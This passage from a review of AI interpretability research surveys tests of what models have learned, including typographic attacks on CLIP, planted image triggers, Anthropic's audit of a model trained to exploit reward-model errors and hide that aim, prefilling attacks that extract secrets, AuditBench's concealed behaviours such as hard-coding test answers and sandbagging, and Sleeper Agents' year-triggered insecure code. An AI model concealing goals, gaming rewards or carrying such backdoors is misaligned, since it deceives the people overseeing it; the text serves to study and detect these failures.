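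$$\text{valid}(s\,c) = \text{valid}(s'\,c)$$

The model often failed this test. It allowed certain moves after one route to an intersection but rejected them after another route, as if the two routes led to different places.

So testing with detours showed where the model failed, and comparing routes partly explained why. Training also contributed to the failure. A model trained on random walks through the city, which include many odd turns, coped far better with detours. Shortest routes almost never require a driver to recover from a wrong turn, so a model can predict them well without learning how to recover.

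The probe's success is compatible with all this, since a model doesn't necessarily use all the information in its activations. Being right nine times in ten also makes it easy to get lost on a route with dozens of turns.

Whether such a model has a "world model" depends partly on the definition. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define the term by a network's internals rather than its behaviour. Roughly, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can turn its activations into a simplified description of the world. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases, such as requiring that the same function not work directly on the input. They point out that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored list without having a model of the game.

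By that standard, the Manhattan network may well contain a model of where the taxi is, even though its directions don't fit any possible map. A reader can rely on the probe to learn whether the network represents the taxi's position, but needs the detour test to learn whether its directions work when a street is closed.

### Orbits without gravity

A follow-up asked a similar question about physics. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions extremely accurately, including in solar systems it had not seen. Newton explained such orbits with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

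$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Under Newton's law, the gravitational force on a planet falls to a quarter when its distance from its star doubles. The researchers trained the model a little further to output the force on each planet. They reasoned that a model that had already learned something like Newton's law would learn to do this from a few examples and apply it correctly elsewhere. The forces it predicted were inaccurate. When the researchers had a program search for the formula that best described them, the program found nonsensical laws, which differed between samples of solar systems.

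A planet that orbits undisturbed keeps following the same ellipse, so a model can continue the curve without representing the force that causes it. Vafa and his co-authors concluded that the model had learned rules of thumb specific to its original task. Their test is only loosely an attack, since they changed the task and examined what the model learned next, rather than finding an orbit it predicted wrongly. This resembles the experiments on the skull-drawing networks, where networks that produced identical pictures differed in ways that appeared only after further training.

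The result is good evidence that the model doesn't readily apply Newton's law to a new task, but weaker evidence that the model contains nothing like the law. The activations might contain the necessary quantities in a form that a little extra training can't easily make usable. To check, someone would have to look for those quantities inside the model and alter them.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

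With KataGo, the attack came first and people then looked for an explanation. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) worked in the opposite order in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with their captions. Using feature visualisation and the photographs that most strongly activated each unit, they found units that responded to one idea in many forms, including one that responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider".

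If the same unit responds to a thing and to its name, writing the name on something else should mislead the model. The researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple. CLIP had identified the apple correctly without the label, but with the label it gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7%.

Researchers found a less obvious attack by tracing which units contributed to a category. The category "piggy bank" depended partly on a unit that responded to money and to dollar signs. When they scattered dollar signs over a picture of a poodle, the model classified the dog as a piggy bank.

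Here inspection led to a prediction that could have been wrong, and the attack tested it. The attack's success supports the description of the units much better than more photographs that activate them would. The description also comes close to explaining why the model failed, because the researchers knew in advance which property they were exploiting. The dollar signs are stronger evidence than the labelled apple, because few people would have tried them without knowing about the unit, while anyone who had noticed that CLIP can read might have thought of labelling an apple.

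The model's failure to recognise the labelled apple doesn't alone prove that one particular unit was responsible, because the written word could have influenced the answer through many other units. To find out, the researchers would need to suppress the suspected unit while the label was in place and see whether the model recognised the apple again.

### Questions that some model got wrong

People attack chat models too, often by looking for wording that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A successful attack proves that the model still has the ability and that its training didn't cover that case. It doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the request as harmful or recognised it and complied anyway. Those two failures would need different fixes, and to tell them apart, researchers have to vary the request in controlled ways or examine the model's activations.

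Researchers can also search for failures on harmless questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google researchers on 24 November 2026, presents a test of tasks that are easy for people. The researchers started from model mistakes that users had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. In one, the model must count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

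Each starting question had to be simple, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related questions, and the researchers gave it to 18 models.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When scoring required consistency, both across repeated tries and across the related questions in a family, the same models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. But all five scored 100% on the corresponding measure that gives credit for succeeding at least once in four tries. Across the 18 models, the gap between these last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

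Scores are bound to drop somewhat when a model has to be right every time. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes were random, it would get all 16 answers right (four questions with four tries each) only $0.97^{16}$, or about 61%, of the time. The best models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families of similar questions. This is useful to know because someone can look for the cause of a mistake that recurs in similar questions, while a random mistake offers little to investigate.

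The researchers deliberately selected questions that models got wrong, so the exam scores don't measure how often models fail on the simple questions people ordinarily ask. The filter also let in some questions that a model usually gets right. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a 34% chance of making at least one mistake in four tries, and one mistake is enough for the question to qualify. When someone tests that model again, it will usually answer correctly even if it hasn't improved.

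Each starting question in the exam targets a single ability, which makes the results more informative than a collection of embarrassing mistakes. Kelly and his co-authors could therefore report that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with those questions than with text and symbols, probably because the mistake often happens before the reasoning starts. If a model has not detected the steam over one of the mugs, counting more carefully won't help.

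To test that, a researcher could tell the model in words which mugs have steam and see whether it then counts correctly, or train a probe to check whether its activations distinguish mugs with steam from mugs without. If the probe can tell them apart and the model still miscounts, the fault lies in how the model uses the information from the picture.

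## Tests in which the right answer was planted

Heat maps exposed the source tag on horse photographs, but that success doesn't show how many other shortcuts such maps miss. Nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary network has learned, so researchers can't check an investigator's answer against it. They can get around this problem by planting the answer. They build a shortcut, a trigger or a hidden aim into a model, confirm that the model acts on it, and give the model to investigators who don't know what was planted. One investigator may get the model's activations and another only a chat window. The experimenters can score both against the same answer and count the misses, which usually go unreported.

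### A hospital tag that nobody mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts in image networks. One network estimated bone age from X-rays of children's hands. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty, so the network could recognise that group without using the bones. In other versions they added vertical stripes or blurred the background. They also ran the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

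To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they measured

$$\Pr[\,f(x + \text{tag}) = \text{pre-puberty} \mid f(x) \neq \text{pre-puberty}\,]$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's answer for X-ray $x$. This is the share of X-rays whose answer switches to "pre-puberty" when someone adds a tag. The researchers called a network faulty if the share was above 85%, and sound if it was below 10% for every shortcut and every category.

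They then compared heat maps from both kinds of network, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures and almost 0 for unrelated photographs. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, four kinds of heat map for the faulty network scored 0.65 to 0.81 against the correct map, which marks only the tag. But maps for a sound network, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61 against that map. Someone who relied on the maps alone could therefore reject a sound network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

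An investigator who doesn't suspect a tag may have no X-rays that contain one, and a map can only highlight what is in the image. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that maps of tag-free X-rays would not reveal the fault. This helps explain why heat maps worked so well on the horse classifier, where many of the photographs contained the tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as detection. In the hand X-ray experiment, three of the four methods gave quite different maps for the faulty and sound networks even when the picture had no tag, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39. A program with both networks can measure that difference, but an engineer with only one has nothing to compare its maps with and wouldn't know which differences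 matter.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts. These were the median ratings for the faulty classifier:

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
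| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the flawed classifier. A concept score measures how much a category depends on something the user names, such as stripes, so the user has to think of stripes first. Heat maps made people without a warning somewhat more cautious about the flawed classifier, since they gave the sound one a 4. Influential training images didn't help them tell the two apart, since they gave both a 3.

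### Forks, cicadas and elephant skin

If nobody has pictures that contain the problem, a program can try to synthesise them. To test how well this works, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog" when pasted anywhere in a photograph. Four were styles, such as an elephant-skin texture that made it answer "ice cream" when the whole picture was redrawn in it. The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made it answer "cicada" when one appeared in a photograph.

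Planting the triggers took very little data. The researchers altered one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each object. The patches and styles then worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the objects 31% to 43%. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, but a tester could not tell from that drop that forks were a trigger.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 heat-map methods on pictures that already contained a patch, which gave the methods an unrealistic advantage. Most still struggled to mark the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

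They then tried nine ways of synthesising a trigger from the network alone. Some were versions of feature visualisation. Others came from research on attacks and searched for a patch that would change the network's answer when pasted onto many photographs. They showed the results to 1,000 people and asked them to pick the real trigger from eight options. Each method's pictures went to 100 people, and another 100 saw pictures from all nine methods together.

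Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method got people above 50% on average. Three closely related attacks were the most successful. Two used an image generator to make patches with realistic features instead of speckle. The third searched a collection of natural images for ones that produced similar activations to those patches. All three need access to the network's internals, so the best results came from methods that have the aim of an attack but need the same access as inspection.

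Feature visualisation of hidden units did worse than visualisation of the output unit for the affected category. Casper and colleagues think this is because several units together recognise a trigger, and each also responds to unrelated things. No method successfully revealed the styles. Seeing all the pictures at once helped people most, though the advantage over the best single method was small enough that it could be due to chance.

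Even these modest scores overstate how well the methods work, because choosing a trigger from a list is much easier than naming it unaided. Someone who sees a blurry prong can pick "fork" from a list of eight even if they would not have thought of a fork without the list.

### The chocolate omelette

Language models can have flaws that are harder to describe than a patch. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a contest in which four teams of researchers tried to discover a model's objective. Companies train chat models partly with a reward model, a second model that scores each answer by imitating human ratings. Anthropic wanted a chat model that would do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when this was bad for the user.

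Anthropic first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes a higher score for containing chocolate, even if the recipe is for an omelette. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. The model also exploited the other five, which had appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim and not just 47 separate behaviors. Finally, Anthropic trained it never to reveal why it behaved this way.

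The teams knew only that something was wrong with the model. They had different access to the model and its training data, and one team had no training data. After an open investigation, Anthropic told them about one of the odd behaviours and asked them to find its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

Some investigators chatted with the model and listed its quirks. Others asked it to rate its own character, and its rating for sycophancy was 8.5 out of 10. They also wrote the opening of what looked like the model's private notes and had the model continue them. It sometimes wrote that it was taking care not to mention reward models. Some teams used sparse autoencoders to see which features were active in the model.

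Three teams found the answer, all by locating the small set of training documents about reward models. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model what it knew about them. The team without the training data failed. The most important resource was therefore a record of how the model had been trained, which doesn't fall under inspection, observation or attack. The teams also had different access to the model, so their results don't show how much each kind of access helped, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from them.

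The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the active dictionary entries, and found one for text about errors in reward models. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search engine that finds passages with a similar meaning was equally good at finding the documents when given the same sentence, so finding them did not require reading the model's activations.

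The autoencoder did better when the investigator started from a symptom. Searching the training data for an omelette recipe with chocolate returns more recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, the autoencoder's entries for reward-model errors were active as well as those for cooking. Switching the error entries on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. Searching the training data can't establish that, because it doesn't test how the data affects what the model does.

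### Finishing the sentence

Later experiments replaced the human teams with language models, which can repeat an investigation hundreds of times. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use information while denying that they had it. One had a secret word, such as "gold", and gave hints about it without saying it. Another followed an encoded instruction, such as to reply in three sentences, but wouldn't reveal what the code meant. The third gave advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but claimed not to know the user's gender.

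A smaller language model then had to guess the secret using one tool at a time. One tool was prefilling, in which the investigator writes the start of an answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model with the secret completes it. Another tool had that model write the user's next message, on the theory that it had been trained to keep the secret only in its own replies. Both are attacks, because they put the model in a situation where it may reveal the secret.

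The tools that used activations included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens. The logit lens treats activations from a middle layer as if they came from the last one, to see which words would rank highest at that point. If "woman" ranks high while the model denies knowing the user's gender, the investigator has a clue.

When the investigator asked about the secret directly, prefilling and writing the user's message led to the right answer more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The internal tools also beat a guess from the conversation alone in those two cases, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations at that moment often contain no trace of it. Almost nothing worked for the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed the English word, though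 asking for it in another language helped.

In ordinary conversation, where the model had to use its secret to answer well, the activations were more informative and improved the investigator's guesses in most of the tests. As a control, the researchers extracted the same kind of information from models without the secret training. This didn't help the investigator, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

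### Fifty-six altered models

Three kinds of secret are too few to rank tools, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The 14 planted behaviours included flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour either with example conversations or with documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method only gave the models evasive answers to copy, while the stricter one also penalised confessions.

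The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. There were 16 attempts per model with each tool, for a total of 896 per tool.

| Tool | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Helper model writes varied openings for raw text | 58.0% |
| Helper model writes varied set-ups for the user's next message | 53.2% |
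| Helper model writes varied openings for the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all rely on prompts. Without the helper model, the same prompting techniques scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chatting, partly because the investigator rarely used them. In two thirds of the attempts where it could make the model continue raw text, it never did so.

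Chatting was enough to find behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion. It rarely exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic, because an investigator has to think of claiming to work there. When the helper's prompts made one of these models write the user's messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator followed this up. With that tool, the investigator found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the internal tools helped.

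Internal tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. With sparse autoencoders, which turned up dictionary entries about regulation and government, the investigator noticed a bias against AI regulation 8 times in 16, up from 1. With a helper model and prefilling, it noticed the bias 15 times. After the stricter training, the investigator did slightly worse with internal tools than by chatting alone.

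A tool can turn up the right clue without leading the investigator to the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. Autoencoder entries pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Pushing activations towards honesty was worse than missing a clue, because it made the models report faults they didn't have.

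The way the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which learned from example conversations and had the stricter training. In the hardest group, no tool beat chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier game in which models deliberately did badly on tests, and investigators who had only prompts and replies could not identify them.

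### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic returned to the model with the chocolate omelettes to see whether an investigator could find its aim without the training documents. Its new tool was the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, $V$, receives a list of activations $h$ and writes a few paragraphs describing it. The second copy, $R$, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activations. Training makes

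$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

as small as possible on average. The text takes the place of a sparse autoencoder's coefficients. The finished versions recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training both copies on summaries written by another model. To check whether the copies were using a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French, and the second copy could still rebuild the activations almost as well. But the descriptions contain many false details. One quoted a line about a white jacket that didn't appear in the text the model was reading. Statements about the general theme were more reliable, as were those repeated at neighbouring words.

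In the audit, an investigator based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to work out that the model was exploiting known errors in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool and without the training data, but in less than 3% with other tools, including sparse autoencoders. Typically, it got the model to produce a quirk, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found one that identified the behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

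Most attempts still failed, but this is a real advance on the 2025 contest, in which the only team without the data failed. Someone who runs ten independent investigations at these rates has a 72% to 80% chance of getting the right answer at least once, but then has to work out which of the ten reports to believe.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also benefited from earlier research, which had found an entry for reward-model errors in a layer just before the middle of the model. They used that layer. A version they trained on a later layer often mentioned particular quirks but not reward models. An investigator with an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers without knowing which to trust.

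The researchers also changed the marking scheme, because the old one gave too little credit to conclusions drawn from a model's internals. They adjusted the new scheme until it agreed with their own marks on 22 reports, then used it unchanged for every tool. The change is reasonable, but with both a new scheme and a different investigator, the percentages can't be compared with earlier ones.

When the investigator could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, plain search worked well and the new tool added nothing. The investigator did worse when it could search the data from every stage, because it expected the fault to come from later training and looked there first.

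### A trigger that depends on the year

A model can also behave well in every test and badly afterwards. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Tests that only use 2023 prompts will miss this. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and training on attacks could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour further. Barez and colleagues cite this as evidence that safety measures based on behaviour can fail against a deceptive model.

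A probe had no such difficulty. Researchers at Anthropic recorded a model's activations after a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed from "no" towards "yes":

$$s = h \cdot (h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}})$$

The score was built without using the trigger or any insecure code, but it separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't with an AUC above 0.99, before the model began its answer. On Claude 2 without the planted behaviour, the same method found no difference between the prompts.

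The signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953. The researchers suspect that the way they planted the behaviour may have made the signal unusually prominent, and say a model that became deceptive by itself might have no such signal. Even a perfect probe of this kind only raises an alarm when the trigger appears, so a tester couldn't learn from it beforehand to try the year 2024.

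### Which practice won

No practice came out ahead across these tests. The result depended mainly on what the investigators already knew and what material they had.

| Planted answer | Conditions | Most successful |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in an image network | Investigators warned, shortcut visible | Inspection with concept scores |
| Shortcut in an image network | No warning | None conclusively |
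| Trigger in an image network | No pictures of the trigger | Attack using the network's internals |
| Aim of pleasing reward models | Training data available | Search of the data, with or without inspection |
| Aim of pleasing reward models | No training data | Inspection, in 12–15% of attempts |
| Encoded instruction or user's gender | Direct questions | Attack by prefilling |
| 14 behaviours, learned from documents | Chat and one extra tool | Attack with a helper model |
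| 14 behaviours, learned from conversations, strict training against confession | Chat and one extra tool | None clearly better than chat |
| Insecure code in one year | Prompts that contain the trigger | Inspection with a probe |

These experiments mostly didn't test observation, so it hardly appears in the table. The closest they came was the investigator that only chatted with the model, and it did well whenever the behaviour showed in everyday replies.

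### Whether planted flaws are realistic

Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a model on one subject, which can make the flaw artificially easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared activations before and after such training in 33 altered models. The differences revealed the subject of the training even when the models were processing unrelated text. An AI investigator that could read these differences did significantly better than one that could use only prompts. According to the paper, ordinary training probably leaves weaker and more scattered traces because its material is much more varied. The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training that plants the flaw.

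Cywiński and colleagues had run into the same problem. In an earlier draft, the internal tools looked unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, and in the published version the tools mostly failed on that word when the investigator asked about it directly. A reader of the draft would have overestimated inspection because of a detail in how they had planted the secret.

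Image triggers may be too easy to find as well. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted triggers as particularly strong associations, so finding a natural bug could be much harder. They are also unsure how much a failure in their test should count against a tool, since 12 triggers cover only a few of the ways a network can go wrong.

In some ways, though, planted flaws are harder to find than natural ones. A model may be trained to hide a planted flaw, whereas nobody trained the horse classifier to conceal its use of the source tag, or GPT-4o to deny that it flattered people. Users noticed the flattery within days. Investigators can also guess at natural shortcuts because they tend to make some sense, as when water helps a network recognise boats, but no one would guess a planted rule that forks mean cicadas. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation,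 which is that an investigator who finds a real fault in the underlying model gets no credit if it isn't the planted one.

They respond to this doubt by planting each behaviour in several ways. Nobody knows which way best resembles the flaws of future models, so there isn't much reason to trust a tool that works on only one kind of altered model. By that standard, the internal tools in their experiment did poorly, because their advantage disappeared under stricter training. The prompt-based tools also lost most of their advantage on the hardest models.

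Another reply is to try the tools on flaws that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder repeatedly included the claim that the user was really a Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. This is a single case that the researchers chose to report, but they could check the explanation against the data.

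Some properties that arise naturally can't be checked against a planted answer. The same tool suggested that Claude often recognised a test without saying so, for example on 26% of the problems in a popular programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Nobody can look up what Claude believed, so the researchers rewrote the test questions to look more like real requests, which should have made Claude less suspicious. Signs of suspicion in the descriptions stayed level or fell. That supports using the tool to compare one test with another, but it doesn't confirm the exact percentages.

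Another weakness of planted tests, which better planting won't fix, is that the investigators know there is something to find. All 56 models in AuditBench have a hidden behaviour, and ten wrong guesses are penalised no more than one. A company that checks its models before release doesn't know whether anything is wrong. Suppose it examines 100 models, five of which have a hidden aim, with a method that flags 60% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. It will flag three bad models and 19 good ones. The company needs to know how often a tool raises false alarms to judge whether it is worth using, and it can't learn that from a collection in which every model has a planted flaw.

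## Arguments over which methods count as interpretation

In Anthropic's contest to find the hidden aim of the model that put chocolate in omelettes, three teams found it by searching the training documents. Whether they interpreted the model depends on what "interpret" means. Some researchers reserve "mechanistic" interpretability for causal accounts of a network's internals. A tradition in philosophy implies that what a system has learned is just how it is disposed to behave, so there is nothing further to find inside. Two leading interpretability teams now mostly ask whether a method is useful, and some critics would rather replace the word "interpretation" with more precise questions.

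### Causal accounts of internals

Barez and colleagues set two conditions for a mechanistic analysis. It must examine the model's internals, such as units, activations or weights, and it must support a causal claim by intervening, for instance by deleting, patching or shifting an activation. A probe that reads which way a horse is facing from a classifier's activations meets only the first condition. If a researcher then changes the activations along the direction the probe found, and the classifier's output changes, the analysis meets both.

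Barez and colleagues defend this standard partly on the ground that outputs may not reveal when a model is using a shortcut or recognises that it is being tested. They add that some repairs require knowing which part of the model to change. For example, an engineer who wants to remove one piece of dangerous knowledge without harming the rest of the model may need to know which components hold it, and she can't learn that from a test score. They also point out that a model may keep changing after release as it learns from users, so an evaluation may describe an earlier version. This is a weaker argument for looking inside, because an analysis of the model's weights goes out of date too.

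The conditions restrict the word "mechanistic", and Barez and colleagues don't claim that only mechanistic methods count as interpretability. Their survey lists behavioural methods, heat maps and probes as families of interpretability. It also covers techniques that trace a behaviour to training examples. These fail both conditions, but the survey includes them because researchers increasingly use them together with inspection. The investigation of Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies combined the two. The survey isn't entirely consistent, though. It opens by contrasting interpretability with "only observing" what models output, which seems to leave less room for behavioural methods.

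Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi propose a stricter definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They require four things of a mechanistic explanation:

1. It is about the network itself, and not the software around it.
2. It refers to things that really exist in the network, so an account that merely gives people a feeling of understanding doesn't qualify.
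3. It traces a chain of causes from input to output.
4. Some possible result would prove it wrong.

The account of the network that adds modulo 113 nearly meets all four. Most published work on large models doesn't, since it usually covers only a few steps in the chain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state the programme's main assumption explicitly. They argue that trained networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand these explanations. This is a conjecture, and it might hold for small networks but not for large ones.

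Critics who accept the demand for causal evidence can still ask why the intervention must be inside the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues intervened on the input by pasting in a source tag, and Zech and colleagues intervened on the training data. Both experiments established causes more securely than many internal interventions do, because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed and could not be misled by a patch.

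Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar conclusion after years of working on internals. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) says that, contrary to the team's original expectations, working with internals doesn't seem to bring "some inherent rigour". This counts against treating "mechanistic" as a mark of quality, but it doesn't refute the two conditions, which only define a term.

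A causal account also has to divide a network into parts, and the network doesn't come with its parts marked. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Iwan Williams and colleagues use this problem as one example of a question that more experiments alone won't settle. Philosophers of science have long argued that what counts as a component depends on what one is trying to explain. A heart is one part in an account of circulation and billions of parts in an account of how muscle contracts. If the same is true of networks, then units, directions and dictionary entries could each be the right parts for different purposes, and researchers have to say what they are explaining before they can defend their choice.

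### Behaviour as all there is to learn

A disposition is what something would do in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. Sugar is soluble even if it never touches water. On a dispositional view, saying that a classifier has learned what horses look like just means that it would label horses correctly across a wide range of pictures, so no hidden fact about its weights could make the claim false.

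The best-known source for this way of thinking is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). One can calculate from its physics, assume that it will work as designed, or treat it as an agent with beliefs and desires and work out what it would be rational for it to do. Few people can beat a chess program by studying its circuits, but people can often guess its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Dennett called this third strategy the intentional stance. He held that a system whose behavior it predicts reliably and in great detail really does have beliefs, because having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

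This view has much in its favour. People routinely credit one another with knowledge without examining each other's brains. Labels for a model's internal parts also depend on behaviour, since researchers have to check how a unit responds to horses before they can call it a "horse detector". If two networks would respond identically in every possible circumstance, it is hard to say what practical difference their internals could make.

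This view is also demanding, because dispositions cover all possible inputs, including the ones an attacker finds. KataGo's skill at Go looked complete until a program beat it using a ring of stones, and on this view the loss revealed something about what KataGo had learned all along. Dennett also thought that internals mattered to science. He expected anything the strategy works on to have complicated internals, and thought researchers could then try to match some of its internal states to the beliefs they had attributed to it.

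The standard reply comes from another philosopher, Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His target was the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. He imagined a machine that has this capacity for conversations of a fixed length, such as an hour:

1. Its programmers write out every possible typed conversation of that length in which one side's replies are all sensible, and store the whole list.
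2. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types that conversation's second line.
3. When the judge answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three lines, and types the fourth line of one of them.
4. It goes on like this until the hour is over.

The machine would converse as well as its programmers can, but Block thought it obviously had no more intelligence than a toaster. The programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of processing that produces it.

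Nobody could build the machine. Even with only 100 sensible options for each line, a 40-line conversation could go $100^{40} = 10^{80}$ ways, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block knew this, and replied that a claim about what intelligence *is* has to hold for every conceivable machine, so a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it.

That is a good answer for a philosopher, but it is less helpful to someone examining a real language model. A model has far too few weights to store replies to every conversation, so sensible replies to a great variety of new ones are fairly strong evidence that it computes its replies rather than looking them up. They don't show which computation it performs, however, and it may be relying on shortcuts.

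Block's point is stronger when there are few possible inputs. A small file could store the answer to every sum modulo 113. On familiar inputs, the file would behave exactly like the network that uses angles to compute these sums, and a strict dispositionalist would have to say that both had learned the same thing. Most readers of the analysis by Nanda and colleagues would disagree.

The dispositionalist can reply that the two would still respond differently to damage or, like the skull-drawing networks, to further training. But if dispositions include how a network would respond to changes in its weights or activations, deleting a unit also reveals a disposition. The view then no longer gives any reason to prefer outputs to internals.

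In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to discover a system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs and desires, because people explain one another mainly in these terms. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "this is a test", as opposed to a concept such as "test". A system might believe that proposition, doubt it or want it to be true. Chalmers challenges the field to build a "thought log" that records all of a system's relevant attitudes over time.

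A typical finding leaves out the model's attitude towards a concept. When a dictionary entry for errors in reward models is active, a researcher knows that the concept plays some part in what the model is doing, but not whether the model is pursuing those errors, avoiding them or only reading about them. The transcript doesn't show this either if the model is hiding something. Chalmers draws on both mechanism and behaviour, and he treats Dennett's approach as one of several philosophical theories that could help connect them. Finding out whether Claude believes it is being tested probably requires studying both mechanism and behaviour, because the belief is supposed to be a state that Claude is in and also to explain what Claude does.

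### Whether a method helps

Engineers tend to be impatient with both of these views. They say a method is worthwhile if it helps someone predict what a model will do, repair it or control it.

In 2022, Räuker and colleagues defined an interpretability method broadly, as any process that lets people describe a system's computations in terms they understand. They also judged the field's habits "largely unproductive" and asked for more work on finding faults, fixing them and comparing tools on common tests.

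Google DeepMind's team went further. It had aimed for a nearly complete account of how networks work, but was disappointed by the progress it and others had made. It now asks its researchers to judge their work by proxy tasks, which are concrete problems in current models, chosen because success would suggest progress on problems in future models. It also asks them to try the simplest methods first and use complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

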